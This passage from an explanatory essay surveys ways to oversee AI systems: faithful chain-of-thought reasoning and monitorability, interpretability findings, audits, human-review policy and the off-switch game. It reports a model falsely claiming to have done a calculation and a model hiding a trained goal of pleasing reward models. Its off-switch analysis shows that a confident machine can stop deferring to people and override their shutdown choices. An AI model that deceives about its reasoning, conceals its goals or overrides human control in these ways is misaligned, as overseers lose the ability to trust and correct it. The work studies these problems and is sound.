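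The faithfulness of a model's stated reasoning also doesn't follow a simple trend with size. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that larger and more capable models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks they studied. In Young's newer and wider set of models, training method and model family predicted faithfulness better than size. That is mildly encouraging, since developers choose the training method.

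OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, meaning that overseers can rely less on its written reasoning. It also reports that Astra is better aligned and less likely to break safety restrictions. A model can evidently behave better while becoming harder to monitor, and OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

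Fortune (2026) reported a related worry about Astra's design, which uses looped Transformers, networks that pass information through the same layers more than once. Several safety experts were less concerned about Astra itself than about the precedent. If other companies take the technique further, models might eventually reason in steps that no human can read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

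### Looking inside instead

Interpretability, the study of a network's internal activity, doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude needed the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily calculate. Claude wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no internal evidence of one. In another experiment, they trained a version of Claude to cater to known biases in reward models. It tended not to reveal this goal when asked, but they found internal features that corresponded to it.

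Anthropic reported in March 2025 that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that a person needed several hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. Some of the results might also have come from the tools rather than the model. The method is therefore more useful for investigating a suspected problem than for monitoring millions of conversations.

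Interpretability also has a limit that better tools won't remove. A perfect reading of a simple click-maximising feed would reveal expected clicks but not users' contempt for their neighbours, because that contempt is in the users. Overseers can use interpretability to learn that a system doesn't represent a harm, which is useful, but somebody still has to study the users to find out whether the harm is happening.

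### Audits against independent outcomes

An audit of this kind compares a system's decisions with something people care about that the system was not trained to predict or produce. For the hospital software, that was active illness. For a feed, it could be what users say they want to see, or their well-being after months with one ranking rather than another. Testing under varied conditions also helps, particularly when the proxy and the intended objective conflict.

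Auditors need to look beyond averages, because a system can harm a small group while improving the overall score. If a chatbot gives harmful advice to 2% of its users, a random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of including none of them. At 0.1%, the chance is about 90%. A much larger sample would find some, but it often takes less work to sample heavily from the people most at risk, provided the auditors have guessed correctly who they are.

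Goodhart's law also applies to the audit. If a company trains a system on the audit measure, the measure becomes another proxy. Choosing among many versions of the system by their audit results has some of the same effect. The measure stays useful for longer if developers keep it out of training and auditors occasionally replace it.

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services each year, including risks from the design of their recommender systems. The systemic risks include harm to public debate, to minors and to people's mental well-being. The companies must then take reasonable steps to reduce these risks and pay for an independent audit.

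This duty suits systems without comprehension because it concerns effects, and nobody has to prove that a feed intended them. But each platform assesses itself first, and the Act doesn't prescribe an outcome to measure, so a platform could write at length about its policies without testing whether its ranking changes people. The Act also gives approved researchers a right to request platform data to study these risks, which could help them find out whether feeds change users' tastes.

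### What human reviewers can and can't catch

Governments often prefer the simpler safeguard of having a person check the machine's output. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes this as fast becoming the default in American policy on government AI.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 40 such policies and finds two flaws. First, evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight these policies require of them. Second, by assuming that they can, the policies let agencies and vendors avoid accountability when an algorithm causes harm, because they can blame the reviewer who approved the output.

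Much of the evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings, correct suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
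|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the machine was wrong, even the experts were wrong more often than right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested annotations. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

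Other studies are more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the effect was much weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their jobs. The radiologists are an exception, since reading mammograms is part of their ordinary work. Training may help in some fields. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the general public. The cadets were not similarly better at accepting correct advice.

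Reviewers also usually see one case at a time, and some harms are visible only across thousands. A doctor considering a Black patient for the hospital programme could not see from that patient's file that White patients with the same score were healthier. Without that comparison, even careful doctors might have corrected little of the software's bias. Similarly, a single post in a feed can look harmless to a moderator even when the sequence of posts is harmful.

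Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The listed uses don't include social media feeds or general-purpose chatbots as such, so many of the systems described here will fall outside Article 14.

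Being aware of a bias that affected experienced radiologists is a modest defence against it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight first as a matter of how an organisation works, and then as a matter of interface design. Overseers need to know that they may override the system, and their careers must not suffer because doing so slows them down. Their training should include cases in which the system is known to be wrong. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) adds that pathologists may lose the skill to recognise a machine's errors if it takes over their routine work, so hospitals have to deliberately maintain that skill.

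Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review that case and approve or reject it. This would at least stop agencies from treating a reviewer's presence as proof that the review is effective.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

All these remedies try to catch a system's mistakes from outside. Russell instead proposes building machines that are uncertain about their objective and so have a reason to ask. His example is someone sent to fetch coffee in a Paris hotel where a cup costs 13 euros. A sensible person comes back to check, because they don't know how much the other person minds the price, but a machine with the fixed objective of fetching coffee has no reason to.

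*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple mathematical model of the idea. A machine has a possible action whose value to a person is U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off. The machine is designed to do whatever is best for the person, but only the person knows U.

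Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through Russell's example of an assistant that might book a hotel for a user called Alice. The assistant believes that the booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, Alice will agree 60% of the time, when the value is positive and averages 30, and refuse the rest of the time. Asking is therefore worth

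0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

The extra 8 comes from avoiding a 40% chance of a loss that averages 20. By the same reasoning, the assistant has no incentive to disable its off switch, because Alice would use it only when that was better for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when, given the machine's information, the action could be either good or bad.

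But Alice may give the wrong answer, perhaps because she misspeaks or is fooling herself about what she wants. If she does so with probability ε, asking is worth 18 − 26ε in the first example. Neth also considers a more confident assistant, for which the value lies between −10 and 90. In that case, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε.

| Assistant's belief about the value | Book at once | Ask, if Alice is always right | Asking is worse if Alice errs more than |
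|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% of the time |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% of the time |

A confident machine therefore stops deferring to people once it expects them to make even rare errors. This is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. But if the machine's confidence is misplaced, the same reasoning leads it to override a person who is correct. Neth argues that the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying people's preferences exactly, but that they now have to specify the machine's initial beliefs about those preferences, which may be just as hard.

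Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes the machine less useful, and that the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that if the person makes mistakes, some uncertainty is necessary for the machine to leave its off switch alone, though it isn't always enough.

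The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an assistant has code to delete some files and can see whether it was written for an old or a new operating system. Only the user knows which system she has. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

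| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to agree only when she has the new system, and the average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best policy therefore sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational user because she can't see the code. Giving people more information doesn't reliably fix this, and Garber and colleagues prove that in some cases it makes the ideal assistant ask less often.

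Other assumptions are open to doubt. In the game, asking the person has no drawbacks, and her decision is the machine's only source of information about what she wants. Neth points out that a machine that gives extra weight to worst cases may avoid learning, and that nothing in current AI designs obviously corresponds to the decision rules in the theorem. The game supports the design principle that machines should allow for being wrong about people's wishes better than it supports any guarantee.

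It also requires much of the comprehension that the simpler systems lack. To take part, a machine has to represent what a person wants as something distinct from its own score, and a click-maximising feed has only the score. The usual reward model for a chatbot isn't much better suited, since it returns a single number without indicating how uncertain that number is.

Russell thinks social media is probably the hardest case, because a feed can change the preferences it is supposed to follow. He doesn't think we can simply forbid feeds from changing preferences, since reading a newspaper changes them too. Users whose politics have shifted usually don't resent the feed, and believe they were mistaken before. If the feed asked them for permission to continue, they would probably give it.
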